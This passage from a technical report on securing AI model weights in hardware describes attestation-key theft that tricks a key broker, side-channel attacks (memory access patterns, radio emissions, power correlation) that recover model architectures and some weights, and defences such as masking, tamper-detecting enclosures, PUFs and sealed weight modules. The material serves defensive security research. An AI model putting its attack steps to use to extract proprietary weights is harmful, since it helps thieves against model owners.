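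When the customer starts the model, the workload asks the broker for a challenge, which is a single-use number. The processor then signs a statement containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a new transport key. The owner can also require a statement from the GPU. The broker checks that the signatures and certificates are valid, that no certificate has been revoked, and that the statement is fresh. If these checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only this workload can decrypt it.

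Someone who has extracted an attestation key can pass all these checks with an ordinary program. The program requests a challenge, copies the measurement of the approved software, creates its own transport key and signs the statement with the stolen key. The signature is valid and the challenge is fresh, so the broker sends the model's key to the attacker. Encrypting the weights with a longer key or a better cipher would not help, because the attacker would still receive the key from the broker.

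If the broker accepts any genuine processor of a certain type, an attacker can buy one, extract its key in a private laboratory and pose as an approved customer, without needing the key from the customer's machine. The owner can revoke the stolen key after discovering the theft, but this only blocks later requests, and the attacker keeps any weights already decrypted.

Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE acknowledges physical attacks on confidential computing and does not claim to have solved them. The company says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers. The public demonstration proves less because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program with made-up evidence. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

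A broker could limit the damage by accepting only specific machines that the owner has inspected and whose location is known. The attacker would then have to extract the key from one of those machines without anyone noticing.

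## Leaks through power, radio emission and memory access patterns

Encrypting memory hides the weights but not the addresses an accelerator reads them from. The accelerator's power consumption and radio emissions also vary with the work it does. Researchers have used these side channels to reconstruct the architectures of many models, in one case from several metres away. Weights are much harder to recover, and a leading attack on a GPU obtained fewer than 10,000 of them.

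### What the addresses reveal

An accelerator usually runs a network one layer at a time. It writes each layer's results to memory and reads them back for the next. Someone watching the memory bus sees the time and address of every access and whether it is a read or a write, even if the data are encrypted.

Suppose during one layer the accelerator reads 4,096 bytes that the previous layer wrote and 4,194,304 bytes that have not changed since the model was loaded, then writes 1,024 bytes. If each number takes one byte, the layer has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. A fully connected layer has one weight for each pair of input and output, and 4,096 × 1,024 is exactly 4,194,304. The observer now knows the layer's type and size without decrypting anything. Half as much weight traffic would suggest 4-bit weights. The observer can also detect connections between distant layers, because the later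 layer reads results that a much earlier one wrote.

GPU traffic is messier because a GPU may split one layer into ten or more small programs, and its caches absorb some of the memory accesses. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack, now known as DeepSniffer, that handles this. For each program, the attack uses the running time, the amount of data read and written, and how long ago an earlier program wrote the data being read. With these measurements alone, it misidentified about 30% of the programs. It therefore also uses a method from speech recognition, which identifies an unclear word from the words around it. The method suits neural networks because some types of layer commonly follow others.

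Knowing the architecture helped the attackers construct images that fooled the victim's model, raising their success rate from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. They did not recover the weights.

Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, can remain ambiguous. The width of such a layer's output is:

output width = (input width − filter width + 2 × padding) ÷ stride + 1

Padding is the border added around the image, and stride is how far the filter moves at each step. With a stride of 1, an image 28 pixels wide produces an output of the same width whether the filter is 3 pixels wide with a padding of 1 or 5 pixels wide with a padding of 2. The amount of weight traffic rules out some combinations, but an earlier attack still left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an image-recognition network.

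In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) removed much of this ambiguity for accelerators whose processing units pass data to their neighbours. In one example, four units work on neighbouring outputs. With a stride of 1, they need inputs 1 to 4 and then inputs 2 to 5, so the second step fetches only one new input. With a stride of 2, they need inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and then 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the second step fetches four. The number of reads therefore reveals the stride. The attack recovered the structures of AlexNet and three other image networks. However, these reads happen inside the accelerator, where they are harder to observe than on an external memory bus.

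Architecture leaks are less useful when the attacker already knows the architecture. Rakin, who led the work on DeepSteal, points out in a 2026 post on the Computer Architecture Today blog that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as Llama. The attacker then mainly has to work out which model it is.

### Recovering the architecture by radio

A GPU's memory clock, voltage regulators and memory refresh circuits all emit radio waves. When the GPU runs a network, its memory accesses vary the strength of these waves, much as a voice does in AM radio. Some earlier attacks needed a sensor very close to the GPU. The attack in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) needed one within millimetres of the power cable.

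*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, an attack in which the receiver sits metres from the target. The receiver and its 5 GHz antenna fit together into a 20-litre backpack. A neural network translates the signal into a list of the target network's layers. Because radio recordings are slow to collect and label, the researchers first trained the translating network on memory-access logs from 2,300 architectures they ran themselves. They then trained it on radio recordings of another 260 architectures and tested it on 260 new ones, which had between 2 and 152 layers and included image-recognition networks and variants of BERT, an early language model.

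The tests used five NVIDIA consumer graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. At one metre with no wall in between, ModelSpy correctly identified the layer type for 97.6% of the time steps in the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as filter size, right. The researchers tested the effects of walls, longer distances and interference only on the 3060 Ti.

| Conditions | Layer type correct | Layer settings correct |
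|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the GPU | 88.4% | 80.7% |

The accuracy for layer types fell to 42.3% at seven metres, and to an average of 70.5% when the attackers had trained on a different generation of graphics card from the victim's.

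The percentages for layer types slightly overstate the result, because long layers count for more time steps than short ones. The reconstructed list of layers needed about one correction for every seven layers on average, and about one for every five in ResNet-101, a deep image network. When the researchers retrained four reconstructed image networks on the original training data, their accuracy was still within one percentage point of the originals. A thief without that data would have only the architecture, because ModelSpy does not recover weights.

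The researchers also recorded emissions from a Llama model and could see its layers in the signal, but they present an attack on such models as a possible extension of their work. Large models run on many GPUs at once, and the GPUs' signals would overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but have not tried this.

### Guessing one weight at a time

An attacker can recover weights using correlation analysis, a method developed for stealing encryption keys. It works because a chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it handles. In a simple model, consumption rises with the number of ones in the binary result of a calculation.

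Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight of 3. An attacker measures the chip's power consumption for the inputs 3, 5, 7 and 9. For every possible weight, the attacker then calculates the four products and counts the ones in each product's binary form. For example, a weight of 3 and an input of 5 give 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones.

| | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 9 | Correlation with measurements |
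|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones if the weight is 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Ones if the weight is 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.39 |
| Ones if the weight is 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | −0.24 |
| Measured consumption | 14.3 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 17.7 | |

The correlation is 1 when two lists rise and fall exactly together and near 0 when they are unrelated. The guess of 3 fits best, though 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones.

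Real chips usually resolve this tie, because they add each product to a running total:

new total = previous total + weight × input

If the attacker knows the previous total, only the next weight is unknown. The attacker finds that weight, updates the total and repeats, so the effort grows with the number of weights instead of the number of possible combinations.

In practice, thousands of other circuits switch at the same time, and their noise may leave the correct guess standing out only slightly. The attacker has to repeat the measurement many times to average out this noise. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so halving the correlation requires four times as many.

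### BarraCUDA and Kraken

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) applied this method to GPUs. Earlier physical side-channel attacks on GPUs had recovered only network architectures. They measured electromagnetic emissions from two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for cameras, drones and similar devices, after removing the heat sinks to place a probe close to the electronics. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and has an identical device to practise on.

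*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later attacked the newer board's Tensor Cores, the circuits that modern NVIDIA GPUs use for most neural network arithmetic.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | EfficientNet, an image network | EfficientNet | Two-layer test network |
| Weight format | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
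| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer | 288 from one layer |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

The recordings for the Jetson Nano took ten days, and aligning them in time took another day or two. For the Orin Nano, each step took one day. Analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take about 40 days on one computer, although the work is easy to divide among several. EfficientNet has millions of parameters, so even the larger result covers less than 0.5% of the model. *BarraCUDA* states that the team lacked the computing resources to extract the whole model, but that a well-funded company or government would have enough.

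The 8-bit attack stopped after the first layer because the GPU adds up four products at once in later layers. The attacker would have to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would avoid this, but the attacker directly controls only what enters the first layer. The team suggested ways to produce such zeros deeper in the network but did not test them.

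*Kraken* gives two averages for the number of recordings its basic method needs, 300,000 and 100,000, and describes both as a large improvement over the millions in BarraCUDA. This somewhat overstates the improvement, since BarraCUDA also reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights. But Kraken's target was harder to attack because it had a faster clock and did more arithmetic in parallel. In one case, combining three measurements of the same weight reduced the number of recordings to just over 10,000.

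Kraken also tested a larger GPU, an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. An antenna picked up the GPU's emissions from 25 cm away, and from 100 cm through glass. Across 300,000 recordings, the signal differed measurably depending on whether one chosen weight stayed the same or changed at random. This shows that the emissions leak information about the weight, but recovering its value is harder. Kraken describes its long-range analysis as exploratory.

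Their measurements also suggest why the architecture can be read from further away than the weights. The GPU's strongest emissions come from its memory clock and mostly show which operations it is performing. The researchers looked for the weights in the core clock's signal, which is much weaker but depends more directly on the arithmetic.

### Parallel arithmetic and billions of weights

If 1,000 similar circuits switch at once and only one handles the target weight, the other 999 add noise. The correlation between the attacker's predictions and the measured signal falls to about 1/√1,000, or 1/32, and the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many recordings.

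Parallel hardware doesn't always help the defender this much, because it often multiplies the same weight by several inputs at once. In the Kraken experiment, one Tensor Core instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs. The researchers predicted the combined power consumption of all 16 multiplications, which turned some of the noise into signal. A large GPU also spreads the work over many processing blocks, so *BarraCUDA* expects an attacker to need several probes.

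A large model also requires far more analysis. At five minutes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would take one computer about 76,000 years, or 10,000 computers more than seven years. Smaller number formats may not save much time, since 8-bit weights took almost as long as 16-bit ones despite having far fewer possible values. Better software could make the analysis faster. An attacker also might not need more recordings for a larger model, because one set can serve for many weights.

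A more realistic target is a public model that a company has adapted with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA adapter might have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Adapting 64 such matrices would give about 4.2 million secret weights. At the same speed, 1,000 computers could analyse them in about two weeks. This estimate assumes that the device keeps the adapter separate, but many systems merge it into the original weights before running the model. It also assumes that the attack works as well on a language model. *Kraken* predicts difficulties with language models because an attacker can choose the words but not the fixed lists of numbers that represent them.

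Most of the research concerns simpler hardware. In a 2024 survey, Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the published attacks and defenses dealt with chips that execute operations one after another, and 37% with parallel hardware (figures rounded). They call this a significant gap, since parallel accelerators dominate real products. Side channels accounted for 54% of the work. BarraCUDA, Kraken and ModelSpy all attack parallel hardware, but the two that recovered weights did so on small boards.

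Rakin concludes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of them. He recommends that researchers look instead for coarser information, such as the signs of the weights or how many are zero, and use it to help train a copy. This would require fewer measurements, but the attacker would need suitable training data.

### Hiding the access pattern

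Hu and colleagues suggest oblivious RAM as a possible defense. It moves data to a new place after every access and reads extra blocks, so an observer learns nothing about the program from the addresses. Common designs may transfer around a hundred blocks for each one the program needs. That would severely slow language models, whose speed already depends on memory bandwidth.

A dense model can use a simpler defense because it reads the same weights in the same order for every token. The designer only has to disguise where layers begin and end and how large they are. Dummy reads can do this, but they add memory traffic. Disguising the layers caused most of DNNCloak's extra memory cycles. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect because the addresses they read also depend on which experts the router picks.

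Xiao and colleagues suggest defending against radio attacks by running dummy models on the same GPU or jamming the signal, but they tested neither. The Wi-Fi experiment gives some idea of what jamming could do. A router a metre away lowered the attack's accuracy at identifying layer types by less than nine percentage points, and at two metres it had almost no effect. A stronger jammer would also disrupt Wi-Fi, and dummy models would slow down the real one. *BarraCUDA* lists metal shielding as another defence but does not test it.

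### Masking and shuffling the arithmetic

Masking can split a weight into random parts, as it does with encryption keys. Take a weight of 7 and an input of 3, using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 255. The chip draws a random number, say 200, and calculates the other part as 7 − 200, which wraps around to 63. It multiplies each part separately:

200 × 3 = 600, which wraps around to 88

63 × 3 = 189

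88 + 189 = 277, which wraps around to 21

The result is correct, and each part looks random as long as the chip draws a new number for every run. But the chip must do two multiplications instead of one, and nonlinear functions are harder to split. An attacker can also combine measurements of both parts, though this takes more recordings. Chips with hardwired weights, such as ITA, would need additional circuits to use this method, because their weights cannot be changed between runs.

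Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If the target could be in any of 100 positions, the correlation at one position falls to a hundredth, and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many recordings. Adding up the signal over all 100 positions reduces this to about 100 times as many. An attack that needs 300,000 recordings would then need 30 million, only 1.5 times BarraCUDA's maximum. Kraken already used a mild form of this summing, averaging over a few clock cycles because the GPU did not always run its programs at exactly the same moment.

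*BarraCUDA* proposes both defenses but tests neither, and warns that masking slows computation. It also suggests a lower-overhead change for 16-bit networks: starting each running total at the layer's secret bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, raising the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. Once the attacker has found that pair, though, the remaining weights are as exposed as before.

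### A noise layer in the stack

In *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security*, Gu, Li and colleagues propose stacking a heat-generating die on top of the computing die. A controller on the upper die switches small heaters on and off in random, non-repeating patterns that complement the activity below. An infrared camera or temperature sensor would detect a mixture of heat from both dies. The chip's own temperature sensors would also report only combined values, so malicious software could not link a reading to a particular circuit.

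The paper proposes this defense but includes no measurements of how well it would work. The noise die would use more power as the working die became busier, and the stack is already difficult to cool. Gu and colleagues do not determine how much noise the defense needs or how much power it would use.

The design is meant mainly to stop thermal attacks, which are a poor way to read weights. Heat spreads through a chip far more slowly than the chip performs a multiplication, so each temperature reading combines the effects of a huge number of operations. The heaters would also disturb power and radio measurements, but an attacker can average out random noise. If the die increased the variance of the total noise tenfold, the attacker would need about ten times as many recordings. A pattern that exactly cancelled the real signal would be much more effective, but it would have to match the arithmetic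 on every clock cycle.

Gu and colleagues also argue that the layers of a stack inherently complicate the signals that leave it. A die on top keeps a probe further from the circuits below, and metal layers may block some of the radiation. But all the dies still draw current through the package. BarraCUDA took its measurements beside power-supply capacitors next to the chip, which stacking would leave exposed. The currents of the different dies would add together there, so the weights' signal would be mixed with others rather than removed.

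## Tamper-detecting packages and sealed weight modules

A tamper-detecting package responds to an attack, whereas buried wires and encryption only make one harder. Sensors in the package monitor the boundary around the chip, and if something crosses that boundary, the device erases its keys or fails to start.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several levels of protection. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly that someone has attacked it, a tamper-resistant one costs more to break than some attackers can afford, and a tamper-respondent one acts when it detects an attack. Evidence alone does little against theft, because the owner can't take back weights that have been copied.

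When it detects tampering, a device that holds only encrypted weights just has to erase the key. An accelerator that keeps readable weights in HBM has to overwrite them, because DRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power. On NVIDIA's Rubin, overwriting all 288 GB at the full memory bandwidth of 22,000 GB per second would take 13 milliseconds, and the chip would need power throughout.

### Meshes and other sensors

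The usual barrier is a mesh of fine conducting lines embedded in the enclosure wall. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes when a drill cuts or displaces a line. The spacing of the lines limits how small a hole the mesh can detect.

Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they spread. A needle or a new hole changes the reflections, so the method covers the whole volume instead of just the wall. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes, so its response to a plastic or glass tool is unknown.

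| Sensor | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Cutting or drilling through the wall |
| Radio | Objects or openings inside the enclosure |
| Temperature, and how fast it changes | Cooling meant to preserve data in memory |
| Voltage | Brief drops or spikes meant to make a circuit skip a check |
| Light | A laser, or an opened lid |
| Radiation | X-ray imaging |

Petrie and Aarne recommend many separate sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one central alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having the defenses also check one another, which would prevent an attacker from studying them one at a time.

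Hardware security modules, sealed devices that store encryption keys and compute with them, have used tamper-detecting enclosures for decades. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, four modules held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. IBM and Private Machines sell the four, and nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defenses. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through the best current enclosures, but they can't say how much this would cost per device.

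### Batteries and false alarms

Sensors need power even when the machine is off, or an attacker could unplug it and open it undetected. A battery inside or outside the enclosure can power them. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest powering chips continuously during shipment, much as carriers keep some goods refrigerated.

The tamper alarm needs a power supply and clock that an attacker can't stop. In the Chypnosis attack described earlier, a sudden voltage drop froze the circuits that should have erased the secrets. A failing battery can also prevent erasure, so the safest design erases the key while there is still enough power, even though an ordinary battery fault will then cause a false alarm.

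False alarms are rare on a single accelerator but add up across a cluster. Suppose each accelerator has one false alarm every ten years on average. A cluster of 10,000 would then have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If a model runs on 72 accelerators and stops whenever one of them erases its key, it would stop about every seven weeks.

When the purpose is to protect weights, the owner can respond to a false alarm by inspecting the accelerator and reloading the model from another copy. In some proposals, the alarm would instead destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, and one-time switches called antifuses that permanently change its circuits. A more experimental option is a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material that burns the chip's surface. If each accelerator had one false alarm every ten years, these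 destructive designs would ruin about a tenth of the operator's chips annually.

Destroying a chip when it detects tampering makes more sense for enforcing an agreement about how the chip may be used than for protecting weights, since a cheater could otherwise remove the controls and keep using it. A weight owner mainly needs the weights erased, but also needs to know that the tamper alarm has gone off, to avoid loading them again into a compromised machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly report that it is intact and that the operator investigate any that miss a report.

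### AMD's sensor die

AMD announced its Versal TR chips in November 2026. These adaptive systems-on-chip combine ordinary processors with FPGA-like programmable logic. AMD bonds a second die containing sensors over the entire back of the compute die, the side from which a laser can read a running chip.

This use of 3D stacking protects the chip rather than hiding its design. AMD had advised owners of its older FPGAs to consider protective enclosures and coatings against the same threat, and Versal TR builds part of that protection into the package.

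AMD says the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with the protection die (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). According to TechRadar, AMD also describes a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but does not explain it. The term probably means that each compute die can identify its own protection die, which would stop an attacker from fitting a replacement. AMD also says the chips have an improved detector for sudden voltage changes and a new one that detects when two supplies change together.

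No one outside AMD appears to have tested Versal TR. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026) reports that production will start in 2028. Based on its own comparison, AMD calls Versal TR the first product of its kind, but only among adaptive systems-on-chip and FPGA-based devices. AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attacks.

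The idea predates AMD's product. According to TechRadar, the French research institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back of secure chips in 2017, with a winding metal line between layers of polymer. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such detectors were highly effective but expensive and highly customized. AMD's main contribution may therefore be offering one as a standard part. Customers can develop a product on the ordinary version of the chip and switch to the protected one later, because both have the same connections and computing resources.

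The announced response to tampering is that the chip refuses to start, which is useful if the weights are encrypted whenever the chip is off. If someone attacks the chip while it is running, the weights and their key are already inside, and it is unclear from AMD's published description whether the sensor die can erase them quickly enough. The die protects only the silicon beneath it, so weights in external memory still need encryption.

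Extending this protection to data-centre accelerators would require moving their heat through the sensor die. AMD's announced products are for embedded systems, and TechRadar notes that they do not change which physical attacks AMD's server processors are meant to withstand.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so the device doesn't have to store the key while it is off. The most familiar kind uses SRAM. When an SRAM cell receives power, small differences between its transistors usually determine whether it starts as a one or a zero, and the pattern varies from chip to chip.

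To bind a model to one chip, the owner can encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, then encrypt that key with the chip's PUF key. A thief who connects a copy of the storage drive to another chip of the same type gets a different PUF key and can't read the model.

Some cells start with different values from one power-up to the next, but encryption requires exactly the same key every time. A simple fix is to use several cells for each key bit. During setup, the chip XORs each cell's starting value with the key bit and stores the results, known as helper data. At each later power-up, it XORs the helper data with the cells' new starting values. This gives several copies of the key bit, some of them wrong, and the chip uses the majority value.

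If each cell has a 10% chance of changing, a 256-bit key needs roughly this much redundancy:

| Cells per key bit | Total cells | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 89% |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.9% |
| 25 | 6,400 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 33 | 8,448 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Better codes need fewer cells, but even 8,448 would take up a negligible part of an accelerator's SRAM. The helper data is a greater concern because it can reveal part of the key. If 60% of the cells tend to start as ones and each key bit uses 15 cells, an attacker who counts the ones in the helper data could guess each bit correctly about 79% of the time. Practical designs therefore have to correct for this bias or use many more cells to derive a shorter, more random key.

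The name "unclonable" is also too strong. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used an ion beam in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* to modify a second chip until its SRAM gave the same response as the original. Other PUFs give a different response to each of many possible inputs. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) showed in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* that machine learning could predict the responses of several such designs from a limited number of examples.

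An attacker may be able to read the key without copying the PUF, by using a needle or laser on the wires and registers that carry and hold the key after the chip derives it. Petrie and Aarne discuss PUFs that can generate many keys, but this does not fully solve the problem, because the chip needs the same key each time it decrypts the same stored data.

An SRAM PUF also doesn't detect when someone opens the package. To detect opening, designers can derive the key from the enclosure, for example from the electrical properties of the mesh in its wall. Drilling through the mesh would then change the key, even with no battery. Since deriving a key can take seconds, Petrie and Aarne recommend adding active sensors that respond in milliseconds while the device is running.

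Error correction is more delicate here because the enclosure must give the same key after temperature changes and years of ageing, but a different one after an attacker makes a small hole. Every extra error that the code tolerates lets the attacker do more damage to the mesh without changing the key. The attacker must not be able to reach the wires and registers that carry the key without first destroying the PUF.

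### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would combine these defenses with a single-purpose accelerator. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proposed device that stores a model's weights and does all the model's computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary. This research agenda, from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organizations, draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked the module eighth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

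The module would resemble a hardware security module but hold a neural network instead of encryption keys. Users could send inputs and receive outputs through a narrow interface that the hardware enforces, but could not run their own programs inside. There would be no operating system or driver for an attacker to take over. Confidential computing on a GPU, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one may expose the weights.

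Inside the module, fixed pathways would connect a write-once store for the weights to a separate area for inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Another circuit would check that the chip performs only permitted operations. Gekker and colleagues argue that a device this simple would be easier to verify mathematically than a commodity GPU. This seems right for the circuits that control access to the weights, but a fast accelerator will be far more complicated than a device that only handles keys.

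They propose five projects:

| Project | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| An interface that limits what outputs reveal | No established theory of safe outputs, unlike for encryption devices |
| An accelerator that can only run inference | Putting the performance of a full GPU inside a sealed device |
| Tamper-resistance requirements for top state attackers | FIPS 140-3, the current standard, was not designed explicitly for them |
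| Attestation, keys and maintenance over the module's life | Updates change the measurements used to verify the device |
| A complete module combining the other four | Probably several years from production |

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states, which is only one part of the module, would take 18 months to four years to develop. They suggest a target of less than 10% for performance loss, and expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security measures do.

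The module's design will depend largely on storage capacity. The 2-trillion-weight model would fill about 2,000 chips if it were stored in on-chip SRAM, as calculated earlier. Four Rubin accelerators could hold it in HBM at 4 bits per weight, but the boundary would then have to protect the memory stacks and the connections to them.

### Sealing a model that fills many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne studied secure enclosures as a way for AI developers to prove what they were using their accelerators for. Protecting weights poses a similar physical problem, because in both cases the attacker may own the building. An enclosure could surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a rack or even an entire data centre.

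A small enclosure has less surface to defend, but data must still travel over links to accelerators outside it. Those links need encryption even if they carry only intermediate results, because such results can reveal the weights, as with the hardwired chips discussed earlier.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of AES encryption and authentication on NVIDIA's H100 by assuming about 75 operations per byte. For the links between GPUs, this gives:

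900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

By this calculation, encryption would use about 11% of the chip's computing capacity for HBM and about 0.5% for PCIe. Dedicated encryption circuits could use less energy, so these figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude. Encrypting the links still seems to be a smaller burden than encrypting the memory.

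A rack-sized enclosure could leave its internal links unencrypted, but a single breach would then expose the whole model. Repair is also harder because opening the enclosure should trigger the alarm, so the manufacturer could seal in spare accelerators instead. If 5% of accelerators fail each year and the operator needs 72 working ones for three years, the enclosure would need 90 for about a 95% chance of still having enough at the end. With an annual failure rate of 1%, 77 would be enough.

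Petrie and Aarne consider NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs communicate through central switches, better suited to using spares than Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid. If repairs are unavoidable, the module has to erase its keys before anyone opens it, and the owner has to check it again before reloading the weights. O'Gara and colleagues also propose pairing components so that they won't work with unrecognized parts.

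A sealed enclosure must also let heat out. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so an enclosure holding 72 of them would have to shed about 86 kilowatts. If the barrier sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

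Power cables also pass through the wall, so an attacker could still measure the module's power consumption or manipulate its voltage. The final voltage regulators should therefore be inside the module, along with the energy store that powers the alarm.

The owner also needs to be able to fix faults in the module's firmware without letting an attacker replace it. The module can reject unsigned updates and older versions with known flaws. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring a set number of parties to approve updates. For a weight module, these could be the hardware maker and the model's owner, so that neither alone could install software that releases the weights.

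Published cost estimates cover only parts of this work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. Their whole programme, which also includes a monitoring processor and software, would cost $10 million to $100 million. A sealed module that erases its keys and withstands attacks by a state would be harder to build than their tamper-evident enclosure, so it would probably take more work to develop. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop stronger tamper resistance commercially to protect their weights.

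### Limiting the outputs

Even a perfectly sealed module has to send out answers, and a hidden flaw inside it could let the weights leak out through them. The interface limits how fast this can happen. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. If the module instead returns the probability of every possible token as a 16-bit number, it releases 512,000 bits per token generated. The table shows how long 1,000 GB of weights would take to leave if every output bit carried part of them.

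| Output for each token | 100 tokens per second | 100,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token only | 169 years | 62 days |
| All 32,000 probabilities | 43 hours | 2.6 minutes |

These are the shortest possible times. They assume text made entirely of stolen data, which would look like nonsense. An attacker who hid the data in normal answers would need much longer. The difference between the rows explains why Gekker and colleagues propose returning only the most likely tokens. They also suggest adding carefully measured noise to the outputs and looking for suspicious patterns in the queries.

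A limit on the number of bits is less effective against distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the answers. A billion tokens of text take up less than 2 GB in this encoding, so a module could release a large training set long before it had released enough data to hold its own weights. Gekker and colleagues consider this an open problem for many uses, and one that researchers must address before a weight module can deliver its full benefit.
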